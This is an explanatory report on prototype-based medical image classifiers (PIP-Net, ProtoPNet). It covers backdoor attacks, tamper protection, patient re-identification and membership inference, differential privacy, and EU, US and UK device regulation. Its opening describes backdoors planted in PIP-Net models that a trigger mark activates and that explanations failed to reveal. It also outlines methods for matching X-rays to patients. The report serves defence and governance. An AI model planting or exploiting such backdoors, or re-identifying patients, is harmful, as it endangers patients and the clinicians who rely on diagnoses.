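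A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when a chosen mark is in the image. The stickers in ISIC acted as an accidental backdoor. A deliberate backdoor is harder to find because developers don't know what mark to look for. The model can perform normally on every image without the mark, so a good result on an ordinary test set does not rule out a backdoor. Baniecki and Biecek planted backdoors in PIP-Net models for ISIC and MURA. The explanations usually did not reveal the backdoors, which had average success rates of about 75% to 97%.

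Inspecting the prototypes therefore cannot prove that a model has not been tampered with, although a suspicious prototype is a good reason to investigate. Prototype pictures come from a limited set of images, and the mark cannot appear in them if none of those images contains it. The explanation for an individual patient also shows only which prototypes matched, not why a mark elsewhere in the image strengthened the match.

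Baniecki and Biecek expect backdoors to be easier to notice in concept bottleneck models, because a doctor can compare a named sign with the image. They did not test this, and they note that nobody had yet studied backdoors in such models.

### Protecting images, data and model files

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that imaging devices store a hash of every picture when they capture it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. The hospital can recalculate the code before diagnosis and reject the image if the code differs from the stored one. The original hash has to be stored where an attacker cannot replace it. Software must also keep the original file, because harmless steps such as resizing change the code. Hashing cannot detect a patch on the lens, because the patch is already in the picture when the device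 calculates the hash.

They also suggest that an independent organisation could analyse the raw images, so that neither the clinic nor the insurer handles them between capture and analysis. This would address the billing motive directly but require hospitals and insurers to agree on common procedures. Hospital software is expensive and slow to update, so a weakness in an installed system could persist for years.

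For training data, the equivalent protection is provenance, a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. If a contributor turns out to be unreliable, developers can remove that contributor's images and retrain the model. Without this record, they might have to discard or recheck the whole dataset. Provenance does not show that a label is correct, so developers also need experts to relabel a random sample of images, particularly those from new contributors.

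A digital signature lets a hospital check who released the finished model and whether anyone has changed it since. The developer signs a hash of the file with a secret key, and the hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. With a case-based classifier, the signature should also cover the prototype pictures and the list of weights. PIP-Net does not use its example patches to calculate a diagnosis, so someone could replace them with more convincing pictures without affecting its accuracy. If a hospital disables prototypes to remove a shortcut, the edited model needs a new signature.

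A signature cannot show that the model was sound when the developer signed it, so a hospital also needs a test set that the supplier has never seen, with images from its own devices and diagnoses confirmed by a reliable method. The test can reveal poisoning that makes the model less accurate, as well as ordinary failures on new patients. It won't reveal a backdoor unless some of the images happen to contain the mark that triggers it. In dermoscopy, the hospital could also cover the skin around the lesion in each image and see whether the diagnosis changes. A change would not prove tampering, but it would identify images that need a closer look. This check would miss a mark on the lesion itself.

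If developers suspect tampering, the safest repair is to retrain the model from trusted data. Refitting only the last layer is not enough, because the hidden behaviour may be in the convolutional layers. Retraining on clean X-rays could still begin with a tampered model, because most medical networks start from layers that someone else trained on everyday photographs. Using a smaller set of trusted images may also reduce accuracy, and developers should measure that loss before replacing the old model.

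Robustness tests could become part of the approval process. Finlayson, Bowers and Ito (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, suggested that regulators assess how well devices resist adversarial attacks. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) calls for mandatory testing after finding that a network trained on ISIC images was vulnerable. A useful test would need to specify the attacker's access and include attacks designed to defeat the particular defence. It should also record whether the explanation changes, because a prototype classifier under attack can still give the right diagnosis while showing the doctor the wrong reasons.

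## Patient images shown as explanations, and privacy

A case-based classifier explains its output by showing doctors images, or parts of images, from patients other than the one they are treating. Ordinary classifiers also learn from patients' images but don't show them to users. Montenegro (2021), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, argued that case-based explanations threaten patients' privacy. A safe version of an image would have to hide the patient's identity, remain understandable and keep the medical evidence it was chosen to show.

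The three main designs differ in how many earlier images they can show and in how easily a hospital can withdraw one:

| Design | What the doctor sees | Earlier images that can appear | Withdrawing one patient's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whole images with their diagnoses | Any image in the archive | Delete it, which may change some votes |
| ProtoPNet | The patch behind each prototype | One per prototype, so 18 in Correia and colleagues' melanoma models | Replace the prototype and test the model again |
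| PIP-Net | About ten patches per prototype | Up to 1,190 patches for the skin model and 750 for MURA | Show a different patch, with no effect on the scores |

Hiding a withdrawn image does not fully remove it from ProtoPNet, because the vector of that patient's patch stays in the model as a prototype. PIP-Net can show patches from many more patients, but only to illustrate its prototypes. In both designs, the withdrawn image still influenced the training of the convolutional layers.

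A patch reveals less than a whole image but is harder to interpret. To make the MURA prototypes easier to understand, Nauta and colleagues printed whole X-rays beside the patches and marked where each prototype matched. A commercial product that did the same would lose much of its privacy advantage over retrieval.

### Matching X-rays of the same person

An X-ray with the name removed can still identify the patient if the anatomy is distinctive. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person. The network turns each image into 128 numbers and computes a score from the differences between the two sets. The data came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients.

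On 100,000 test pairs of images, half of which paired two images of the same person, the network had an AUC of 0.994. Another version recognised 97% of same-person pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken 12 years apart. New diseases in the later image made almost no difference. The network did equally well on images without implants or other foreign material. Heatmaps suggested that it relied mainly on the ribs and the outline of the lungs.

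Packhäuser and colleagues also ranked a collection of X-rays by similarity to a given X-ray. Shrinking an image offers little protection, since the top match was the same patient 99.6% of the time at full resolution and 97.6% at 224 by 224 pixels, the size that PIP-Net uses.

To identify the patient in an image, an attacker needs another X-ray of a known person, perhaps from a stolen disc or a data breach. A match reveals whatever the collection records about that person, such as a diagnosis. The attacker also needs some reason to think the person is in the collection. The best pairwise network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people, so comparing one X-ray with 100,000 images of strangers would produce about 1,800 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity avoids this long list, but it returns a closest match even when the person is not in the collection.

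These experiments used whole chest X-rays, so their percentages don't apply to the bone classifiers. A hand or ankle has no ribs to compare, and a prototype patch shows only part of the bone. The surgeon who inserted an unusual combination of plates and screws might still recognise a patch that shows it.

Doctors are much worse than software at recognising patients from X-rays. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read ten chest X-rays and returned at least a day later to read 12 more, six of which were follow-up images of patients they had already seen. The 33 readers in the main analysis said they remembered 50% of the repeat patients, but also 20.2% of the new ones. They correctly recalled the patient's pseudonym or place in the sequence in only five of 396 readings. At these rates, if a reader had seen one patient in a set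 of 1,000 before, only 0.25% of the patients they said they remembered would be that person. Fink and colleagues deliberately made recognition easier than it would be in most research collections, although a doctor who had treated a patient for months might remember more.

### Tattoos, birthmarks and moles

A dermoscopy image covers a much smaller part of the body than a chest X-ray. Wider photographs of skin are more likely to identify the patient. *Data After Death*, an article on the records of burn patients, warns that a photograph that doesn't show the full face may still identify someone by an ear or part of the outline of the face. Friends and relatives may also recognize a tattoo or an oddly shaped birthmark. Dermoscopy usually shows only a fragment of such a mark, and a prototype patch shows even less. Smartphone photographs, such as those in PAD-UFES-20, need more careful checking.

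A mole can also link two photographs of the same patient, because each mole has its own pattern of pigment. Removing a melanoma takes it off the body, but anyone with an earlier photograph of it could still match the two images. Blurring the pattern would hide the patient's identity, but it would also remove the detail a dermatologist needs.

### Text and data left in the file

An image file can contain identifying information besides the picture of the patient's body. Hospitals store X-rays in DICOM format, and the file's header can contain the patient's name and date of birth. Fink and colleagues note that patient information may remain in these headers, in text printed over the image, and in the surrounding display. Photograph files can also record the time and location. Exporting only the pixels removes the header but leaves any text in the picture itself.

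Even large projects can miss such text. In 2017, Google and the US National Institutes of Health planned to publish 100,000 chest X-rays. According to Packhäuser and colleagues, Google cancelled the release two days beforehand, after the institutes reported that the images still contained personal information.

PIP-Net similarly revealed text left in a few of the Dutch hip X-rays, which the hospital had anonymised before the study. One prototype from the label-free stage of training matched this text in the upper-right corner of the images. Nauta and colleagues do not say whether the text identified anyone, but they suggest using prototypes to check whether all identifying information has been removed.

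Developers can use the prototypes to check anonymisation before anyone outside the hospital sees the images. If they find a prototype that shows identifying text, they can search the whole dataset for matches and remove the images or cover the text. But prototypes form around recurring patterns, so this check could miss a name that appears in only one image. Developers would still need software that looks for text in every image.

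### Membership inference

A model can reveal information about its training data even if it never displays a training image. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. This works because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on images they were trained on. The attacker usually needs the person's image and the model's prediction for it, but not the model file.

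To measure the risk for each patient, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. For every image, they compared the confidence of the models that had trained on it with the confidence of those that had not. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, the attacker's AUC for that image is

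$$\theta = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the model's confidence, on a logarithmic scale, with and without the image in the training set. The function $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 1, the AUC is 0.76. If the means differ by 3, the AUC is 0.98, and the attacker can identify members with few errors.

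Attacks on most patients did little better than guessing, but attacks on a few succeeded almost every time, so the average across all patients understated the risk to those few. One of the datasets, Fitzpatrick 17k, contains 16,523 images from dermatology atlases. About one in ten of these images had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with the largest vision transformer tested on the dataset, while none did with a small network. The transformer was also much better at diagnosis, so the extra accuracy came with a greater privacy risk.

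People with uncommon findings often faced the greatest privacy risk. In a mammography dataset, findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable images as in the dataset overall. Knolle and colleagues suggest that a model has to fit unusual cases closely to perform well on similar ones later. If so, images of rare skin cancers could be especially hard to keep private.

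The design and training of the final layers also matter. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained different final layers on the same fixed features from chest X-rays. The attack's overall AUC was 0.694 for a single linear layer and 0.907 for a larger network, although the two diagnosed about equally well. The network that supplied the features had already been trained on the same dataset, so Askari and Golnari treat these results as an upper bound. ProtoPNet and PIP-Net also end in a linear layer, but their convolutional layers are also trained on patients' images, so they may not be as well protected.

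The harm from a successful attack depends on who is in the training data. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) points out that being in a dataset of cancer patients reveals that a person has had cancer. An attacker who finds someone in MURA learns only that they had an X-ray of an arm or hand at Stanford. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns health records, argues that detecting membership is not in itself a privacy risk, particularly when the training data contain no names. An attacker who already has the patient's image and diagnosis may learn little more from detecting membership.

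### What a perfect match gives away

ProtoPNet presents the images behind its prototypes as training cases, which reveals that they were in the training set. Hiding the pictures would only partly solve this, because submitting the original image would still produce the highest possible similarity score, as its patch matches the prototype exactly. Retrieval systems have the same weakness, because an archived image has a similarity of 1 to itself. Rounding or hiding the scores would make such a match harder to notice, but would also remove part of the explanation.

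PIP-Net stores no patch vectors, so a presence score near 1 doesn't single out a training image, but the model could still be vulnerable to ordinary membership inference. Switching to heatmaps would not necessarily be safer. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found that explanations calculated by tracing a prediction back through a network can leak significant information about whether an example was in the training data.

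### Showing only patients who have agreed

The simplest remedy is to ask patients for permission and display only the images of those who agree. The doctor still sees a real case with all its diagnostic detail. In PIP-Net, developers can choose each prototype's patches from these patients' images without changing any diagnosis. They should check that the chosen patches match the prototype strongly, or doctors will get a poor idea of what the prototype detects.

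Developers using ProtoPNet could restrict prototype projection to patches from consenting patients. The nearest permitted patch may be further from the learned prototype, so they would have to check whether accuracy falls. A retrieval system limited to the same patients would have a smaller archive and might lack close matches for rare diseases.

*Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* warns that consent to public release is problematic because the risk of identification changes over time and is hard to quantify. For example, a patient who consented before software could match X-rays could not have considered that risk. Showing the images only to clinicians who log in would reduce the risk and make it easier to honour a later withdrawal of consent.

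### Changing the patient's identity in the picture

Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, tried to change the patient's identity in an image while preserving the signs of disease. Their network splits an image into three vectors, for identity, medical features and everything else. During training, it swaps one vector with another image's, and a penalty discourages changes in the other two. To anonymise an image, a second network generates an identity vector unlike those of the training patients, and a decoder produces the new image.

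In tests on chest X-rays with and without pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the anonymisation method reduced the rate at which a recognition network identified the original patient from 77.2% to 10.6%. A disease classifier's accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 78.4%.

The privacy result depends on how good the recognition network is, and this one was fairly weak. Packhäuser and colleagues' network recognised 92.5% of same-person pairs from the same public source, CheXpert, so it might identify more of the anonymised patients. No clinicians judged whether the new images were medically convincing.

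The altered image is no longer a real case, and it may lose fine detail. Even when the network redrew an image without changing the identity, its structural similarity to the original was only 65%, where 100% means identical. Pleural effusion can cover a large area, but a hairline fracture or an irregular pigment network may be only a few pixels wide. In dermoscopy, separating the patient's identity from the disease may be impossible, because the pattern that identifies a mole is also the evidence for the diagnosis.

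Developers could at least check whether the classifier still matches an anonymised picture to the same prototype. A match would show that the picture still contains what the network responds to, but not that it looks right to a doctor.

Fully artificial cases, such as those from ABELE, do not show a real patient either, and ABELE's images were least accurate for the rarest lesions. Artificial images are also not automatically private. Knolle and colleagues cite attacks that recovered training images from other image generators, so developers should compare each generated lesion with the training data before displaying it.

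### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a model. Consider two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in whether they include a certain patient. For every set $S$ of models that training might produce, the method guarantees that

$$P(\text{model from } D \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{model from } D' \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including a patient in the training data can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. The software achieves this by limiting each patient's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

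In Knolle and colleagues' tests, stronger protection made membership inference less successful. At $\varepsilon = 1$, however, the risk for some patients exceeded the guaranteed limit, because the guarantee covered single images and these patients had contributed several. A bone X-ray model would need a guarantee that covers all of a patient's images, since MURA contains several views from each examination. Federated learning, which trains a shared model while keeping the data at each hospital, does not prevent these attacks, because they target the finished model.

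Packhäuser and colleagues warned that differential privacy makes models less accurate, which is a serious drawback in diagnosis, but Knolle and colleagues cite newer work in which strong protection reduced accuracy very little. Even so, Physics World (2026) reported that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy. Developers should measure the loss of accuracy separately for rare diseases, because noise is most likely to hide patterns that appear in only a few patients.

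Training with differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one patient, but it doesn't protect the images displayed beside the diagnosis. These can show real cases in full detail, so they still need consent or anonymisation. In ProtoPNet, the projection step, which replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest training patch, would also break the privacy guarantee unless the patches came from outside the protected data. PIP-Net has no projection step, so developers could train it with differential privacy and illustrate its prototypes with images from a separate group of patients who have consented.

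## Medical-device rules and hospital practice

Software that makes a diagnosis from an X-ray or a photo of a mole counts as a medical device in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Researchers can freely edit their own copy of PIP-Net, but once a company sells such a model for diagnosis, the law determines who may change it, what the company must tell doctors, and who must be told about mistakes.

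### Products in use

In the EU, a manufacturer puts the CE mark on a device to declare that it meets the rules. An independent certifier called a notified body has to check this first for all but the lowest-risk devices. Great Britain also accepts the CE mark. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether a product is worth using.

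| Product | Maker | Purpose | Position in the NHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM | Skin Analytics | Sorting patients with suspected skin cancer | Conditional use for three years |
| Moleanalyzer pro | FotoFinder | Helping to decide whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion | Outside the scope of the assessment |
| BoneView | Gleamer | Fractures, ages 2 and over | Conditional use for two years |
| RBfracture | Radiobotics | Fractures, ages 2 and over | Conditional use for two years |
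| Rayvolve | AZmed | Fractures, any age | Conditional use for two years |
| TechCare Alert | Milvue | Fractures, any age | Conditional use for two years |

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allows hospitals to use the four fracture products in urgent care only while they collect further evidence, and only once the products have regulatory approval. A fifth product may be used only in research, according to pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE*. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says the three-year period for DERM is meant to confirm that the product is effective and worth its cost.

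The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared fracture-detection products including BoneView and Rayvolve. In 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that measures how a skin lesion scatters light instead of photographing it. The device displays a recommendation to investigate or monitor the lesion. If the recommendation is to investigate, it also displays a score for how closely the reading resembles those of malignant lesions, but it doesn't show the doctor any earlier cases for comparison.

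The other products also give little explanation. DERM returns the most serious diagnosis it finds possible and recommends whether to refer the patient. BoneView draws a box around a suspected fracture. It is unclear whether any product in the table uses prototypes, since NICE describes the fracture products only as standalone software with "AI-derived algorithms".

According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, NHS hospitals can use DERM autonomously, so it can discharge some patients without a clinician looking at the image. For these patients, an explanation such as a scoring sheet could not help a doctor catch a missed melanoma, although it could help an auditor later.

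### What the FDA asks for

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a melanoma classifier is still a device, no matter how good its explanations are.

The FDA sets out its expectations for AI devices in three main documents:

| FDA guidance | Subject | Status |
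|---|---|---|
| AI lifecycle | Design, testing, transparency and AI-specific threats | Draft, January 2025 |
| Change control plans | Advance approval of model changes | Final, August 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | Security of devices that contain software | Final since 2023, revised in June 2025 |

The first document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is the most relevant to explanations but has the least force. The FDA's page still marked it "Not for implementation" in July 2026. The FDA lists the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents it will publish if resources permit.

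In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends that makers tell users the model's inputs and outputs, how they tested it, how well it works in different groups of patients, and where it is likely to fail. It suggests giving this information in a model card, a short standard summary. For a PIP-Net product, a useful card would also include warnings that the class scores are not probabilities and that the example patches are not used in the calculation.

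The FDA also lists threats that ordinary software security may not cover, including poisoned training data, inputs altered to cause a wrong result, model theft, and leaks of training data. It asks manufacturers to describe their controls against such threats.

Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must already give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, and a list of the software components they used. The list does not necessarily record who trained a medical network's pretrained layers, so it may miss a backdoor in their weights.

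### Approving a change before making it

A maker that improves a model after authorisation may need a new FDA application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan can cover changes the maker foresees. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the maker can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

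The maker's plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Changes may apply to every copy of the device or only to those at certain hospitals, but the device must keep its intended use. The National Law Review dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024.

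Disabling a shortcut prototype would suit such a plan because the change is specific and easy to test. Suppose the plan lets the maker disable any prototype that matches objects outside the lesion, as long as sensitivity does not fall and specificity falls by no more than two percentage points on any group of test images. Nauta and colleagues' edit to PIP-Net's sticker prototypes would pass, because it raised sensitivity and lowered specificity by at most 1.8 points, both on images with stickers and on those without. A plan that required overall accuracy to stay the same would have blocked it.

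### Two European laws for one device

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies to diagnostic software in the EU and classifies it by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Diagnostic software is usually at least class IIa, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. According to NICE, DERM has a class III certificate. Manufacturers must manage risks, provide clinical evidence, protect the software against unauthorised access and monitor the device after sale.

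The AI Act adds a second set of duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI device counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. Most diagnostic software must therefore comply with both laws.

Article 13 of the AI Act, on transparency, requires that hospitals be able to interpret a model's output and use it properly. The instructions must therefore state the model's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and describe any features that help explain the output. The article does not require a model to be interpretable by design, and a heatmap or a prototype display could each form part of a compliant product.

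Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. It doesn't require a doctor to check every image. A prototype display may help with oversight, but in the lung study by Gallée and colleagues, example images made wrong advice more persuasive, which suggests that makers should test whether the display helps doctors oversee the system.

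Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the product's life. Where appropriate, makers must address attacks such as data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack, so technical standards and notified bodies will have to determine what is good enough.

Patients gain less from the EU AI Act than doctors do. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

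### Which date applies to medical devices

The duties in Articles 13 to 15 will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by a year because standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus sets an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for a separate list of high-risk uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

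Device makers wanted the MDR to be the only route for AI requirements. Taylor Wessing reports that legislators gave machinery a similar arrangement but refused it for medical devices. The Commission can still waive particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of checks.

A reform of the MDR could change this again. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements for AI devices and allow certain updates without repeating the full assessment. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the Council, so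 makers cannot yet rely on these changes.

A maker that sells at least one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter for public hospitals.

Repairing an old model after August 2028 might make it subject to the full AI Act, which would not apply if the maker left the model alone. The MDR still obliges makers to correct unsafe devices, so they could not lawfully ignore a dangerous shortcut. But the cost of a new assessment could discourage them from repairing a minor one.

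### A hospital finds a shortcut

Suppose a European dermatology clinic uses a CE-marked PIP-Net and notices that a prototype of a coloured sticker strongly raises the "benign" score. A technician with the model file could set that prototype's weight to zero in seconds.

A dermatologist may disregard the sticker row when judging one patient, because that is a clinical decision and leaves the device as it was. Setting the weight to zero changes the result for every later patient. The maker's stated accuracy would no longer describe the clinic's version, and the clinic could become legally responsible for it:

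| Law | Who takes on a maker's duties | What the original maker needs for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| MDR | Anyone who changes a device in a way that may affect its compliance | For class III, the notified body's approval if the change could affect safety or performance |
| AI Act, from August 2028 | Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system | A new assessment if the modification is substantial, unless the first one covered it |
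| US device law | Anyone who significantly changes a device's performance or safety specifications | A new application if the effect could be significant, unless a change plan covers it |

The clinic should therefore leave the edit to the maker. This is also the safest course in Great Britain, which has its own device regulations and is outside the AI Act. Until the maker fixes the model, the clinic can stop using it on images with stickers or suspend it altogether. The clinic should send the maker the affected images and scoring sheets, with patients' identities removed.

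Hospitals that build their own models have more freedom. The MDR lets a health institution make and use a device in-house if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The institution must run a quality system, document the design and keep the device in-house. The hospital could itself disable the prototype, but it would have to do the testing a company would otherwise do.

The maker should retest the whole model and compare its sensitivity and specificity before and after the edit, separately for images with and without stickers and for each type of camera and skin tone. It should also repeat Nauta and colleagues' test, in which stickers are pasted onto images.

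The display needs testing too, because an edit can leave some images with no score for either class, as happened with the hip X-rays. Doctors should try the new version on such images before the maker releases it.

### Testing on local images

A hospital can check how well an authorised model works on its own patients without changing the model. It has strong reason to do so, because Correia and colleagues' models detected far fewer melanomas in images from other hospitals than in images from the archive they were trained on.

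The safest way to start is to run the model in the background, so that it produces results that no doctor sees, and compare these with confirmed diagnoses. The number of diseased cases limits what the test can show. If the model catches a share $p$ of $n$ melanomas, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the model catches 85 of 100 melanomas, the margin of error is 7 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 540 melanomas, more than many hospitals could collect in a reasonable time. Hospitals with similar equipment could pool their results, but each should still check its own images for obvious failures.

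NICE reports that Skin Analytics charges less per referral if the hospital shares the biopsy results of lesions that DERM has assessed. This gives hospitals a reason to return useful data, but the data leave out patients whom the software has discharged, because nobody takes a biopsy from them. To find missed melanomas, a hospital has to follow up these patients, for example through a cancer registry, or ask a dermatologist to re-examine a random sample of them.

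### Logging results with their explanations

For every image, a hospital should store the model version, the class scores, the matching prototypes and the final diagnosis. If a prototype later turns out to be a shortcut, staff can then search the log for the patients whose results depended on it. If the hospital stored only the final diagnoses, staff would have to run every image again, perhaps on a model version the maker has since replaced.

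The log should also include the doctor's opinion from before they saw the model's result, because the hospital cannot measure over-reliance on the model without it. Recording these opinions takes extra time, so a hospital might do it only for a sample of cases.

From August 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals to keep the classifier logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for skin cancer, because a melanoma that the model misses may be found much later. The logs contain health data, so keeping them longer requires a legal basis and strict access rules.

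### Watching for drift by scanner and skin tone

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. Badgeley and colleagues' networks identified the scanner from a hip X-ray almost perfectly, so a new scanner could plausibly change a model's results even if its images look the same to a radiologist.

Confirmed diagnoses arrive slowly, but staff can immediately monitor the share of images that the model flags. If it normally flags 10% of images, chance will seldom move that share by more than two points in a batch of 1,000. A rise to 13% after a scanner change deserves investigation, but it does not prove that the model has become worse, since the mix of patients may also have changed. With a part-prototype network, staff can check which prototypes' presence scores shifted most.

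Skin tone is harder to monitor because patient numbers are small. Dermatologists classify it on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Skin Analytics' *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* reports that NICE recommends that a dermatologist review patients with types V and VI after DERM has assessed them. Skin Analytics estimates that about 2% to 4% of patients have these skin types and would otherwise be discharged by DERM.

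In a clinic with 1,000 patients a year, that is 20 to 40 people, few of whom are likely to have melanoma. A clinic could go years without enough cases to measure DERM's sensitivity in this group, so the extra review is a sensible precaution. Hospitals also need to pool their data. In the EU, the Omnibus helps by letting hospitals process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect bias in a high-risk system.

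### Protecting the archive and reporting errors

A device maker can secure its model but not the hospital's image archive. The classifier needs permission to read images but not to overwrite the originals, and few staff need permission to overwrite them. The archive should record every change, and software can check each image against a hash computed at capture. The evidence for these controls comes from laboratory attacks that used altered images, not from trials showing that the controls prevented harm.

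Hospital staff also need a simple way to report a wrong result, including one that a doctor caught in time. A missed fracture can look like an ordinary human error, so the report form should ask whether the doctor used AI and automatically attach the image, the model version and the explanation. One person in the hospital should review all the reports, because a faulty prototype may be obvious only after several similar mistakes.

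In the UK, NICE directs staff to report problems with medical devices to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme. If a device may have caused a death, an American hospital must report it to both the FDA and the maker within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the maker by the same deadline. In the EU, the MDR requires the maker to report serious incidents to the authorities. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require a hospital that identifies a serious incident to inform the maker immediately.
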